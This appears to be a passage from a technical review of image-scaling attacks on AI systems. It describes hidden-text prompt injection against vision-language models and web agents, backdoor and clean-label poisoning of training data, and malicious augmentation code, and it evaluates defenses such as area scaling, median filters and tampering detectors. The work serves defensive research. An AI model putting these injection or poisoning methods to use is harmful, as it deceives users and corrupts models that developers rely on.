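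The calendar theft also depended on the firm's setup, which connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links apps. Zapier's default configuration approved every action without asking the user. Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* reports a response from Google. According to a brief summary on the financial news site AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but said that the risk arose only if users manually disabled safeguards, and that the default configuration was not vulnerable.

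That is a reasonable answer to the theft, since a request for confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop it. But it doesn't address the mismatch between the picture the user uploads and the one the model receives, which doesn't depend on Zapier. The same summary mentions no change to how Google's products shrink images.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to strengthen the attack by repeatedly adjusting each picture in response to the model's answers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20 pictures and reported success in 87 of 100 trials with one adjustment method and 91 of 100 with another.

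These results deserve caution. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks without adjustment, but neither number appears in the results. The query counts are also odd, because each round of adjustment requires a query to the model, yet the first method averaged about 23 rounds per success and only about 12 queries per trial.

A more serious problem is that Zeeshan and Satti don't report testing the altered pictures on the model without downscaling. A picture tuned to a model's answers might be an ordinary adversarial example that would work at any size. The attack succeeded between 86% and 92% of the time with every scaling algorithm the team used, which would be surprising if it relied on altering the particular pixels that one algorithm samples. The team takes this as a sign that the attack exploits something common to all downscaling, but we would also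 expect similar rates if downscaling played no part.

### Alterations that smoothing does not remove

The attacks of 2017 to 2020 mostly relied on scaling algorithms that skip pixels. Two studies from 2026 describe attacks that work even when the software smooths the picture properly.

*CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines two faint alterations in one picture. The first is fairly coarse and misleads image classifiers, as in an ordinary adversarial example. The second is fine detail that counteracts the first, so a classifier usually still classifies the full-size picture correctly. Downscaling or JPEG compression removes the fine detail but leaves the coarse alteration, and the classifier then gets the picture wrong.

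The team tested the attack on one photograph from each ImageNet class. Classifiers that developers had hardened by training them on adversarial examples labeled more than 84% of the altered pictures correctly on average before preprocessing. After preprocessing, the attack fooled them up to 96.3% of the time. The attack was less well hidden from ordinary classifiers, which labeled about 63% of the pictures correctly before preprocessing.

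Unlike the attack that hid a wolf in a picture of a sheep, this one doesn't require exact knowledge of the preprocessing. It worked with area scaling as well as with nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic scaling. When the team added cropping, filtering or sharpening before the downscaling and compression, its success rate stayed above 89%.

It also defeats an inspection method that works well against the original attack, which is to look at the shrunken copy. The sheep picture turns into a wolf when shrunk, but these pictures still look the same to a curator because only the classifier's answer changes. Zou and colleagues tried the attack on services from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, where it outperformed the six other attacks in the comparison. Those companies had promised fixes in 2019, but the new attack works differently, so its success doesn't show whether they delivered them.

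In the second study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend the shapes of written instructions into busy scenes such as foliage or woven fabric. At full size, the surrounding texture obscures the letters. Shrinking the picture averages the texture away and makes the letters readable. Because the text is part of the picture's coarse structure, smoothing helps to reveal it.

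The team made 300 test pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and asked four models to describe each one, both at full size and shrunk to 64 by 64. An attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden text in the small version but not in the full-size one. The success rates were 60.33% for GPT-4o, 57.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.33% for Gemini-3-Flash, an average of 58.75%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have newer models, but the study includes no figures for them.

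The average fell quickly when the pictures shrank less, to 17.68% at 128 pixels a side, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. Sixty-four pixels is far smaller than the input of most image models, and Zhao and colleagues call it a stress test. The attack mostly failed at realistic sizes. The definition of success also doesn't cover human viewers. A person might still notice text that a model fails to report at full size, and the team doesn't claim otherwise.

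Zhao and colleagues then placed the pictures on web pages visited by AI agents, which navigate sites and click on things for a user. The agents noticed the hidden instructions more often than in a baseline condition, 67.67% of the time against 37.33% for Gemini-3-Flash and 30.33% against 12.67% for GPT-4o. They seldom acted on the instructions, however. Gemini-3-Flash acted in line with the attacker's aims in 4.00% of cases, against a baseline of 2.33%, and GPT-4o did so in 3.67%, against 1.67%. With 300 cases, the differences are only five or six incidents for each agent, which could be due to chance.

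In a separate experiment, the team tested several defenses on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Area scaling only lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 67%, and blurring and JPEG compression did no better. A detector called ScaleGuard was more effective. It compares the full-size picture with nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling algorithms, and rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the copies but not in the full-size picture.

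ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The team then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining to get around it. The new attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. The detector rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures in the two tests, which is encouraging, but 110 pictures are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Each check runs a model on ten versions of the same picture, and the team does not report how long that takes.

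All the attacks from the sheep pictures onward targeted models that had already been trained. To change what a model learns, an attacker has to get altered pictures into its training data, and enough of them have to survive preprocessing.

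## Can preprocessing hide poisoned examples in a training set?

A careful reviewer can often spot ordinary poisoned images, because whatever the attacker wants the model to learn has to be in the picture or its label. Image scaling can hide a black trigger square or a faintly blended dog until the image is scaled down for the model. The reviewer who opens the full-size file sees only specks or faint noise.

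Hiding the square doesn't hide a wrong label, though. If the attacker adds the square to a ship and labels it "frog", the reviewer still sees a ship labeled "frog". To make the label look right too, the attacker has to hide the whole picture, so that the reviewer sees a frog labeled "frog" but the image shrinks to a ship with a square in the corner. The first published experiments hid only the square or the faint dog, and later ones hid larger changes.

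### The first experiments

Quiring and Rieck tested whether poison still works when scaling hides it. They trained a small neural network on 40,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The pictures are 32 pixels a side, the same as the network's input, so they needed no scaling that could hide an attack. The team therefore enlarged them to 256 pixels a side and let TensorFlow's default bilinear scaling shrink them again. At that ratio of 8, at most 1/16 of the pixels in the large picture affect the small one.

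For the backdoor, they made each of the ten classes the attacker's target in turn and averaged the results. When they altered 5% of the training data, the network assigned almost every test picture with a black square to the target class. Its accuracy on normal pictures barely changed.

The team compared this ordinary backdoor with two hidden versions. The first used scaling to conceal the square only in pictures submitted to the finished model, and the second also concealed it in the training pictures. Neither version lowered the success rate, as expected, since the network received almost the same pixels each time. The experiment confirms that hiding the trigger does little to weaken the attack, but it provides no new evidence about how well backdoors work.

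The second version would suit an attacker who plans to use the trigger in the physical world. The training files would look clean, and the attacker could later put a real mark on a road sign without any scaling trick.

The square contrasts strongly with its surroundings, so hiding it left unusual noise in that corner of the full-size picture. Quiring and Rieck thought a quick check would probably miss the noise.

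They tested the clean-label attack on 50 random pairs of classes. For a dog and a cat, the blend was:

blended picture = 0.3 × dog + 0.7 × cat

Scaling then hid the blend inside the original cat photograph. The attack succeeded more often as more pictures were altered, and hiding the blend made the attack only slightly less successful. Quiring and Rieck plot these success rates as curves and give no percentages.

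Scaling hid the faint, blended-in image of a dog better than the black square. The blended image changed the whole picture only weakly, so it became a noise pattern that the team could not see even on close inspection. Automated detectors did better on the blended images than on the squares until the team adapted the attack to evade detection.

These results come from a setting that was easy for the attacker, who knew both the scaling algorithm and the input size. The large pictures were enlargements of tiny ones, so the results are weak evidence of how well the noise would blend into the detail of a real photograph. Poisoning 5% of the training set also takes 2,000 pictures, a high number that Quiring and Rieck attribute to their simple trigger, which they had not tried to optimize.

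### Larger photographs and standard models

Two later studies used standard models and needed far fewer altered pictures.

In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem of the unknown input size by making pictures that revealed hidden content when resized to any of three common sizes (96, 112 and 224 pixels a side). One test used 4,921 training photographs of 60 public figures. They hid photographs of other people, each with a blue square added, inside correctly labeled photographs of one target person.

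When trained on data that included 59 poisoned photographs, the classifier ResNet18 identified everyone with a blue square as the target person, at all three sizes. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 95.8% at the largest size, compared with 95.7% for a model trained without poisoned photographs. The same poisoned photographs also worked on VGG16, another classifier. With only 30 poisoned photographs, 0.61% of the training set, the attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time on ResNet18.

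The attack was easier to find than that percentage suggests. The target person had only 90 photographs in the training set, and 30 is a third of that number. A reviewer who looked closely at that person would have had many chances to notice something odd.

The poisoned photographs were also only 448 pixels a side, twice the largest input size. In the viewing test by Quiring and colleagues, people missed most altered pictures only when this ratio was above 5. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the altered picture looked less like the original as the attacker hid more pictures in it, though using a larger original reduced the difference. The high success rates therefore show that the backdoor works, but not that a reviewer would have accepted the pictures.

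*TransCAB* (2022) extended the attack to object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. The attack was meant to make a detector miss anyone wearing the trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. At full size, each poisoned photograph showed a scene without the wearer, and its labels were correct. After downscaling, the wearer appeared without a label, so the detector learned to treat the wearer as background.

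The team poisoned 20 of 14,041 training photographs (0.14%) and tested the detectors on 16 videos of real scenes. YOLOv4, a popular detector, missed the wearer about 90% of the time when the team chose the 20 photographs carefully, but only 59% of the time with one random selection.

The results also varied between detectors. Photographs made for YOLOv4 succeeded 86% of the time on its predecessor, YOLOv3, but only 36% of the time on CenterNet, which has a different design. Poisoning 0.5% of the training set raised the success rate on CenterNet to 98%.

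*TransCAB* gives FLIC, a collection of pictures of people, as a realistic target for such an attack. FLIC's creators paid online workers to annotate the pictures, then checked the results by hand and rejected unsuitable images. An attacker who supplies images to a project like that has a reason to make them look right at full size.

### What other preprocessing does to the poison

If the software shrinks a picture to a size the attacker didn't plan for, the hidden content generally doesn't appear. In the attacks on public figures and object detectors, the model then trains on an ordinary, correctly labeled picture, which does no harm.

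An earlier resize is therefore a serious obstacle to the attack. *TransCAB* and Wang and colleagues both tested a defense that resizes each picture to a random intermediate size and then to the model's input size, and it disrupted the attack in both studies. However, traces of the hidden picture can get through when the intermediate size is a whole-number multiple of the final one, such as 192 pixels before a final 96.

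The extra resize that many web images go through for storage is a weaker obstacle because its size is fixed. An attacker who learns about that resize can target it instead. Only a random size keeps the attacker from knowing the size in advance, and the two teams tested random sizes on pictures made for a single resize.

Using several fixed sizes offers less protection. *TransCAB* estimates that covering YOLOv4's three common input sizes would take about 60 poisoned photographs instead of 20, and Wang and colleagues' method covers several sizes with one photograph.

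An attack is harder when the attacker can't narrow the image size to a few possibilities. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, increasingly accept images at varying resolutions.

The analysis in *Seeing is Not Believing* implies that random cropping helps only if it comes before downscaling. If the training software takes a new crop from the full-size file each time it uses an image, the model will rarely receive the hidden image intact.

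The closest published test is again *TransCAB*, where the backdoor survived in detectors trained with random mirroring, color changes and rescaling. *TransCAB* also found that resizing to an unexpected size cancels the attack, so these random changes probably came after the resize that revealed the wearer. Knowing that a team uses random augmentation is therefore not much reassurance without knowing the order of the steps.

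Compression is another complication. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) points out that most backdoor experiments train directly on altered images, whereas real datasets are usually stored and transmitted first.

### When the attacker supplies the code

An attacker can also leave the dataset alone and tamper with the preprocessing software. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies this for data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each picture so that the model handles variety better. Developers often take augmentation code from public libraries without reading it.

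The attacker in this study never touches the stored dataset and can't observe the model during training. The malicious code only processes pictures and labels on their way to the model. The team built three versions.

The first attack uses an ordinary change to the picture, such as rotating it by 45 degrees, as the trigger. The code rotates some training pictures and changes their labels to the attacker's chosen class. The second attack uses a neural network trained to generate extra training pictures, some of which show the wrong class and contain a trigger but keep the original labels.

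The third version tampers with AugMix, an augmentation method that normally combines simple image changes at random. The malicious code instead chooses combinations that together push the model toward the backdoor. It leaves the labels unchanged, and an unmodified copy of AugMix could have produced every one of the resulting pictures.

The table gives one result for each version. Trigger success is the share of test pictures with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

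| Version | Test pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures without the attack | Accuracy with the attack | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and changed labels | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.66% | 100% |
| Picture generator | Handwritten digits | 99.25% | 83.30% | 99.65% |
| Chosen AugMix settings | CIFAR-10 | 83.83% | 79.10% | 95.77% |

Only the first version left accuracy almost unchanged. Other simple changes also worked well as triggers. Blurring and color inversion succeeded at least 95% of the time on all three picture collections the team tried, while flipping the picture upside down lowered accuracy by up to about three percentage points. The generator lowered accuracy much more, from 84% to 53% or less on a second collection, of handwritten characters from many alphabets. A developer would probably investigate such a drop, even without suspecting an attack.

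The AugMix version lost between four and five percentage points, which a developer might attribute to bad luck or poor settings. But the malicious code has to train a substitute for the victim's model while it runs, which takes a noticeable amount of time. In the test, the substitute also had the same architecture as the victim's model, an advantage a real attacker might not have.

The three versions call for different checks. Reading the code or comparing labels before and after augmentation would expose the rotation attack. The generator's code looks normal because the backdoor is in its learned parameters, but the pictures it produces reveal the attack. The AugMix attack can be found by reading the code, since its pictures look normal.

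Inspecting the model input works when a single picture or label is visibly wrong, but not when every item is legitimate and the harm comes from how someone selected them. Rance and colleagues therefore advise developers to check both the source code and the output of external augmentation libraries.

The experiments used small images and image classifiers, so the success rates may not carry over to large models. Anyone training a model of any size still has to trust the preprocessing code.

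### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

In 2019, *Seeing is Not Believing* warned that scaling attacks would make data poisoning stealthier, but its team had no evidence that anyone was using them that way. There still appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using image scaling to poison a training set.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the poisoning experiments on a large or multimodal model. Recent work on scaling attacks, including papers by Zhao and colleagues and by Zeeshan and Satti, targets models that have already been trained. Researchers who poison the training data of vision-language models have used other methods. *CBV* (2026), for instance, uses an image generator to make poisoned pictures that look similar to clean ones and still match their descriptions.

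Attackers have compromised machine learning software, which makes the malicious-code scenario more plausible. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites a 2022 incident in which a compromised component used by PyTorch let attackers steal SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates malicious code, distributed with a language model, that finds secrets in a user's training data and lets the attacker extract them later. Both attacks steal information, but code with that kind of access could also change what a model learns.

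*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports on an open campaign to poison training data. Its organizers ask website owners to hide links to faulty data in their pages, where the programs that collect text for AI companies will find them. The faulty data includes computer code with deliberate errors. This attack doesn't depend on preprocessing, because the errors are present both before and after it.

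The lack of known image-scaling attacks is only weak evidence that none have occurred. A successful attack would leave files that look normal, and the victim might never connect a model's odd behavior with a few training images. But an attacker may have little reason to use scaling, because it mainly helps to deceive someone who looks at the full-size image, and nobody looks at most images collected from the web.

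## Which ways of preventing scaling attacks hold up?

The most reliable way to prevent an image-scaling attack is to shrink pictures with an algorithm that gives every pixel about equal weight. Most image libraries include one. Such algorithms make it very hard to hide one picture inside another, but they don't stop subtler alterations.

### What a safe algorithm has to do

Image-scaling attacks work because many scaling algorithms build the smaller image from a few scattered pixels of the original. Quiring and colleagues derive an ideal scaling algorithm from this weakness.

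The ideal scaling algorithm uses every pixel at least once, so its kernel must always be at least as wide as the scaling ratio. It also gives all the pixels in the window the same weight, because pixels with weights near zero barely affect the output. Overlapping windows add further protection.

Area scaling uses every pixel with equal weight, though its windows only touch. A short calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a block of n pixels has an average brightness of s, and the attacker wants the new pixel to have a brightness of t. The changes to the individual pixels, δ₁ to δₙ, must then average t − s. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so:

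(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ÷ n ≥ (t − s)²

This means the altered picture must differ from the source at least as much as the target differs from a shrunken copy of the source. The scaling ratio doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger picture gives the attacker no advantage. With nearest-neighbor scaling, the average squared change can be n times smaller, where n is 100 at a ratio of 10.

This protection takes extra time, and Quiring and colleagues think the delay could be too long for some real-time systems. The delay matters less for training data, which developers usually prepare in advance.

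Equal weights also blur the picture, which can remove details a model needs to recognize an object. Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend area scaling only if the blur does not harm later steps.

### Attacks designed to beat area scaling and Pillow

Quiring and colleagues tested area scaling against adaptive attackers. The original attack handles rows and columns separately and doesn't work on area scaling, so the team designed two new attacks. One spread small changes across every pixel in a block. The other changed as few pixels as possible and set them to the brightest or darkest value.

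Both attacks produced the target image every time. To find out what they had done to the full-size picture, the team used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, a standard measure of how closely two images match:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ average squared difference)

The result is in decibels (dB), and higher values mean a closer match. The team counted results above 25 dB as strong matches and results below 15 dB as failed attacks. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, 25 dB means a typical difference of about 14 levels per pixel, and 15 dB means about 45.

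The altered pictures had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 8.6 dB when the attack spread its changes and 6.7 dB when it changed as few pixels as possible, which correspond to typical differences of roughly 95 and 118 levels. The second attack usually had to change about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. The team found that both attacks had largely overwritten the source and that parts of the hidden picture were visible in every case.

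The team then made the attacker's task easier by choosing, for each target, the source photograph that looked most like it when shrunk. In the 100 best pairs, the averages rose to 16 dB and 12 dB. The first figure is slightly above the team's threshold for failure, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether the attacks failed. The team based its verdict on looking at the pictures, where the target was still visible every time. It reports no viewing test with outside participants for area scaling, which would have been stronger evidence.

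An attacker who chooses the source image this way also has less control over what that image shows. The best match for a hidden image of a wolf might be a photograph of a sofa, which would look odd in a folder labeled "sheep".

Pillow's smoothed algorithms were also hard to attack. The standard attack had left the target picture visible at full size, so the team limited how much the attack could alter most of the pixels and tried again on 120 pairs of pictures with scaling ratios between 4 and 5. The limited attack never succeeded against bilinear scaling and produced the target only once (0.83%) against bicubic scaling. That picture still showed obvious traces of the target at full size.

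Neither defense removes the altered pixels, which still contribute a little to the scaled-down picture. In the team's tests, the remaining traces weren't enough to make the classifier identify the picture as the target, but they sometimes stopped it from identifying the original. A model trained on such a picture would get a slightly noisy example instead of the one the attacker chose.

### Repairing the pixels that matter

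Some developers can't easily change their scaling algorithm, because a finished model may perform worse with a different one. For them, Quiring and colleagues designed two filters that clean a picture before the existing algorithm shrinks it. The selective median filter works as follows:

1. It uses the scaling algorithm and output size to work out which original pixels will affect the small picture.
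2. It places a window around each of these pixels, twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling ratio.
3. It ignores any other pixels in the window that will affect the small picture, since an attacker may have changed those too.
4. It replaces the pixel at the center with the median of the remaining ones, which is the middle value when they are in order of brightness.

The usual algorithm then shrinks the repaired picture. A few extreme values hardly affect a median, so an attacker generally has to change about half the pixels in the window to set the median to a chosen value.

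The selective random filter uses the same windows but copies one randomly chosen pixel from each. This is faster because it needs no sorting, but it makes the picture noisier.

Both filters stopped every standard attack in the team's tests. The table shows how often the classifier VGG19 gave the same answer after filtering as it gave for the original picture. The ranges cover seven combinations of library and algorithm.

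| Pictures | Median filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 99.6–100% | 88.1–97.7% |
| Unaltered | 98.9–99.6% | 89.1–98.0% |

The random filter did about as poorly on unaltered pictures as on attacked ones, which suggests that its errors come from the noise it adds rather than from remnants of the attack.

The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio. In a test on 2,000 pictures, both filters were much slower than plain nearest-neighbor scaling but took only a little more than a tenth of the time VGG19 needed to classify a picture.

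The team also designed attacks on the filters. The attack on the median filter succeeded only when the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and the random filter required even more changes. Changing even 20% left clear marks on the full-size picture. In a viewing test of the attack on the median filter, participants noticed the hidden picture in the vast majority of cases. The team attributes the few exceptions to distortion so strong that people had trouble recognizing anything.

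Quiring and colleagues proved the minimum number of changes an attack on the median filter needs to succeed, but their proof assumes that the filter's windows don't overlap. In practice they do, so the evidence for the filter's strength comes mainly from the experiments.

The filters are less practical for training data because they have to be set up for a particular scaling algorithm and final size. Someone who publishes a collection of full-size photographs can't know how every later user will shrink them. If a pipeline shrinks each picture twice, a filter set up for one resize doesn't protect the other. Area scaling adjusts to any size, but a pipeline has to use it at every resize.

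### What happens when a developer turns on smoothing

Lohn tested the simplest remedy, turning on TensorFlow's anti-aliasing option. He hid each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs inside another picture. The outer pictures were 2,000 pixels a side, and the hidden ones were 299, the input size of the classifier InceptionV3. He also tried the results on VGG16, which takes pictures of 224 pixels a side.

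The table shows how often each classifier's top prediction was correct for the outer picture, and how often InceptionV3's was correct for the hidden picture.

| Test | InceptionV3, outer picture | InceptionV3, hidden picture | VGG16, outer picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, default scaling | 86.9% | none hidden | 71.3% |
| Attacked pictures, default scaling | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% |
| Clean pictures, anti-aliasing | 85.0% | none hidden | 69.0% |
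| Attacked pictures, anti-aliasing | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% |

InceptionV3 recognized the hidden pictures about as well as ordinary ones when anti-aliasing was off, but no more often than chance when it was on. Anti-aliasing lowered both classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures by about two percentage points, which Lohn attributes to blurring. He also warns that anti-aliasing can make shrinking a large picture orders of magnitude slower.

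VGG16 never recognized the hidden pictures, because they appeared clearly only at 299 pixels. But fragments of them got into its input and cut its accuracy on the outer pictures by about half, so an attack aimed at the wrong size can still damage a picture. Anti-aliasing removed most of this damage too.

Lohn concludes that anti-aliasing eliminates the threat, "at least as posed in the current work", but his attacker did not try to get around the smoothing. Quiring and colleagues tested Pillow, which smooths in a similar way, and their results are better evidence that smoothing withstands an attacker who knows about it.

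The accuracy loss is also less of a concern if a team adopts smoothed scaling before training rather than after. Lohn tested finished classifiers, which can lose accuracy after a change in preprocessing just because they learned from images prepared differently. A team that starts with smoothed scaling can avoid this mismatch by using it throughout.

### Why a small change is harder to stop than a hidden picture

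The main objection to these defenses comes from *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz. They accept that the defenses stop hidden pictures, but ask whether an attacker can still use weaknesses in scaling to hide the much smaller changes that make up an adversarial example.

Of the five defenses examined, only the random filter removed the attacker's advantage. The other four were the median filter and three methods for detecting tampered pictures.

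In one experiment, the attacker could send a classifier 20,000 test pictures and see only its final answers. Attacking the classifier directly with small pictures succeeded 53% of the time, within a fixed limit on how much the picture could change. With large pictures and OpenCV's unprotected bilinear scaling, the rate rose to 90%. The median filter reduced it to 67%, still above the 53% achieved without a scaling step to exploit.

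A small example shows why the median filter is weaker here. Suppose a window contains nine pixels with these brightness values:

80, 88, 94, 98, 100, 101, 105, 112, 120

The median is 100. To hide part of a much brighter picture there, the attacker might need a median of 200. That means raising five of the nine pixels by 80 to 100 levels each, which would be easy to see. But an adversarial example might need a median of only 105, which the attacker can get by raising just two pixels, the 100 and the 101, to 105.

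These two changes total nine levels, whereas raising the average of the same window by five would take 45. The median filter resists large changes well, but it still lets an attacker make a small change with less total alteration to the pixels than equal weighting would require.

The random filter is equally likely to pick any pixel in the window, so over many picks its output averages to the window's mean. An attacker can't tell which pixel it will pick, so they have to alter all of them to be sure of the result. Gao and colleagues tried to defeat the filter, including with full knowledge of the system, and found no way to gain an advantage.

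Averaging doesn't make a model safe from adversarial examples, because someone can still alter the whole picture slightly and the alteration will survive. But the scaling step no longer helps to conceal it. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should use scaling algorithms that are robust by design rather than rely on filters added in front of weak ones.

This objection matters less for training data than for a finished classifier, because the attack needs thousands of answers from the model and a poisoner usually acts before the model exists. The median filter should still stop poisoning that depends on replacing one complete picture with another.

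The faintly blended dog in Quiring and Rieck's experiment is a harder case because it shifts each pixel by only 30% of the difference between the dog and the cat, which takes smaller changes than a complete replacement. Gao and colleagues didn't test poisoning, and their results don't show how much of such a blend would get through a median filter. With area scaling, the blend has to be at least as strong at full size as it is in the model input. A reviewer then has a fair chance of seeing it, but may still miss a faint dog.

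Area scaling, or another smoothed algorithm that uses every pixel, is therefore the better choice for a new training pipeline. The median filter is more useful for protecting an existing model that depends on a weaker scaling algorithm.

### Pictures that survive averaging

Even perfect averaging can't guarantee that a picture will look the same at every size. In *Resolution Attack*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that show one thing in their coarse shapes and another in their fine detail. One example looks like a guitar at full size and like a dog when shrunk. They report that such pictures often fooled standard image classifiers.

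Smoothing reveals the dog because the dog is in the coarse shapes. It likewise reveals the instructions that Zhao and colleagues blended into foliage and fabric.

This doesn't contradict the calculation for area scaling, which assumes that the attacker wants to preserve a particular source picture. An attacker can instead use an image generator to create a scene that suits the hidden content, so there is no original to compare it with. Quiring and colleagues gave their attacker some of this freedom by matching each target with the most similar photograph available.

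When Zhao and colleagues tested defenses, a simple median filter did no better than area scaling, and covering random parts of the picture had no effect. They didn't test the selective median filter designed by Quiring and colleagues, but it would probably do little better, since the hidden text doesn't depend on a few sampled pixels.

These attacks have practical limits as a way of poisoning data. Zhao and colleagues' attack mostly failed at realistic sizes, and the generated scenes have to pass as ordinary photographs. A person who looks at the small copy can see the dog or read the text, which is one reason Trail of Bits advises developers to avoid downscaling where they can and to show users a preview of the model input.

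### Does it help to keep the preprocessing secret?

An attacker who doesn't know how a company shrinks its pictures has to guess, so keeping the method secret might be an easy defense. The best evidence on whether this works comes from a system that doesn't handle pictures.

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, in equal parts from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model it was using in Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with a copy could make Magika misidentify a file 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the file.

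The team then tested whether Google could protect the system by using a private model that read slightly different parts of each file. The attacker knew the general method but not the exact positions. Attacks prepared on a single substitute model worked much less often against the private one.

But an attacker with more computing power could train many substitutes, each with different positions, and look for changes that fooled all of them. With enough substitutes, the success rate rose above 90% again. The attacker could also study the private system's answers to narrow down the likely positions, which reduced the computing power the attack needed.

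*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in attacks on image classifiers. Adding one unknown preprocessing step made the attacks up to seven times less effective. But attackers could identify the step with a few hundred queries, and the attacks then worked as well as they had on the model alone.

Nasr and colleagues had more success with a secret key. Before a file's bytes reach the model, their system scrambles them with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds. An attacker with 512 substitute models then succeeded only about 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

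The key works better because there are far more possible keys than sensible places to start reading a file. But it doesn't help if the attacker obtains it, and an attacker who makes enough changes or sends enough test files can still succeed. More rounds of encryption also made the model much less accurate. Nasr and colleagues don't know whether the method would work for harder tasks, and a model that has to recognize objects in photographs would probably be less accurate if the software scrambled the pixels first.

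Image scaling is closer to the secret positions than to the secret key, because an attacker has only a few common algorithms and input sizes to consider.

Secrecy may help somewhat more during training, because a poisoner can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. But Wang and colleagues made images that each worked at three input sizes, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the exact size. Keeping the settings secret also prevents outside auditors from reproducing the model's input, which they need to check what the model learned from.

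## Can tampered images be found in a dataset?

Area scaling and the median filter can keep a hidden picture out of the model input, but they don't detect the tampering. The curator therefore has no reason to look for the person who altered the file or for other files from the same source.

In their 2023 study of detection, Quiring and colleagues give several reasons to look for tampered images. People who download a public image collection, or are about to release one, may want to check that it is trustworthy. Signs of an attack can also help identify the attacker. A one-time check may suit a team that finds robust scaling too slow, and a detector can protect a proprietary system whose components nobody can change. The researchers recommend using detection alongside prevention, not as a replacement.

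The check for tampering has to happen before the images are shrunk, because the traces are in the full-size files. A downloader that stores only shrunken copies, as img2dataset does by default, discards those traces.

### Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again

"Seeing is Not Believing: Camouflage Attacks on Image Scaling Algorithms" (2019) automated the scaling attack and also proposed two tests for it. Both tests shrink the image, enlarge the result to the original size, and compare it with the original. An ordinary photograph becomes blurred but otherwise stays the same, while a tampered one turns into the hidden image.

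The tests convert both versions to grayscale and differ in what they compare:

- The histogram test counts the pixels at each of 256 brightness levels.
- The color-scattering test calculates how far, on average, the pixels at each level are from the center of the picture. This takes some account of where the pixels are.

Either way, each version of the picture gives a list of 256 numbers, and a low similarity between the two lists suggests an attack. In the 2019 team's example, the histogram similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture of a sheep and 0.50 for one that hid a wolf.

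Quiring and Rieck ran the histogram and color scattering tests on their poisoned pictures, with thresholds set so that 1% of clean pictures would raise a false alarm. The histogram test caught 94.5% of the clean-label pictures, each of which hid a faint image from another class, and color scattering caught 48.2%. Neither test reliably detected the black trigger square.

The square was too small to detect by comparing the picture with a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged again. Resizing reveals the square but leaves the rest of the picture the same, so the two versions still match almost everywhere. In the 2023 study, a similar square covered 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the shrunken picture, or about 0.45%. Blurring alone can easily change the brightness counts by more than that.

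Both tests also caught far fewer of the faint images once Quiring and Rieck matched the brightness counts and kept only the pictures for which this worked best.

### Three tests and a vote

*Decamouflage* combines three tests and flags a picture if at least two of them do. The first shrinks the picture, enlarges it again, and compares the result with the original directly instead of comparing their brightness counts. The second replaces each pixel with the darkest one in its neighborhood, which tends to bring out the hidden picture, and compares the result with the original. The third converts the picture into a frequency spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is, and counts the bright spots. Ordinary pictures usually have one, in the center, while altered pictures usually have several.

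The team set its thresholds on one image collection and tested them on 1,000 altered and 1,000 clean pictures from another. The vote was right 99.9% of the time. A curator may have no examples of an attack, so the team also set the thresholds using clean pictures alone. The vote was then right 99.8% of the time and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean pictures.

These results are less reassuring than they look because the altered pictures all hid a complete second picture, not a small trigger, and the team didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector.

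Some of the individual tests also did much worse when Quiring and colleagues repeated them with more scaling algorithms and libraries. Counting bright spots was 50% accurate, the same as guessing. It raised no false alarms, so it can't have caught any altered pictures. The darkest-pixel test scored 65% or 85%, depending on how it compared the pictures, whereas *Decamouflage* had reported about 99%.

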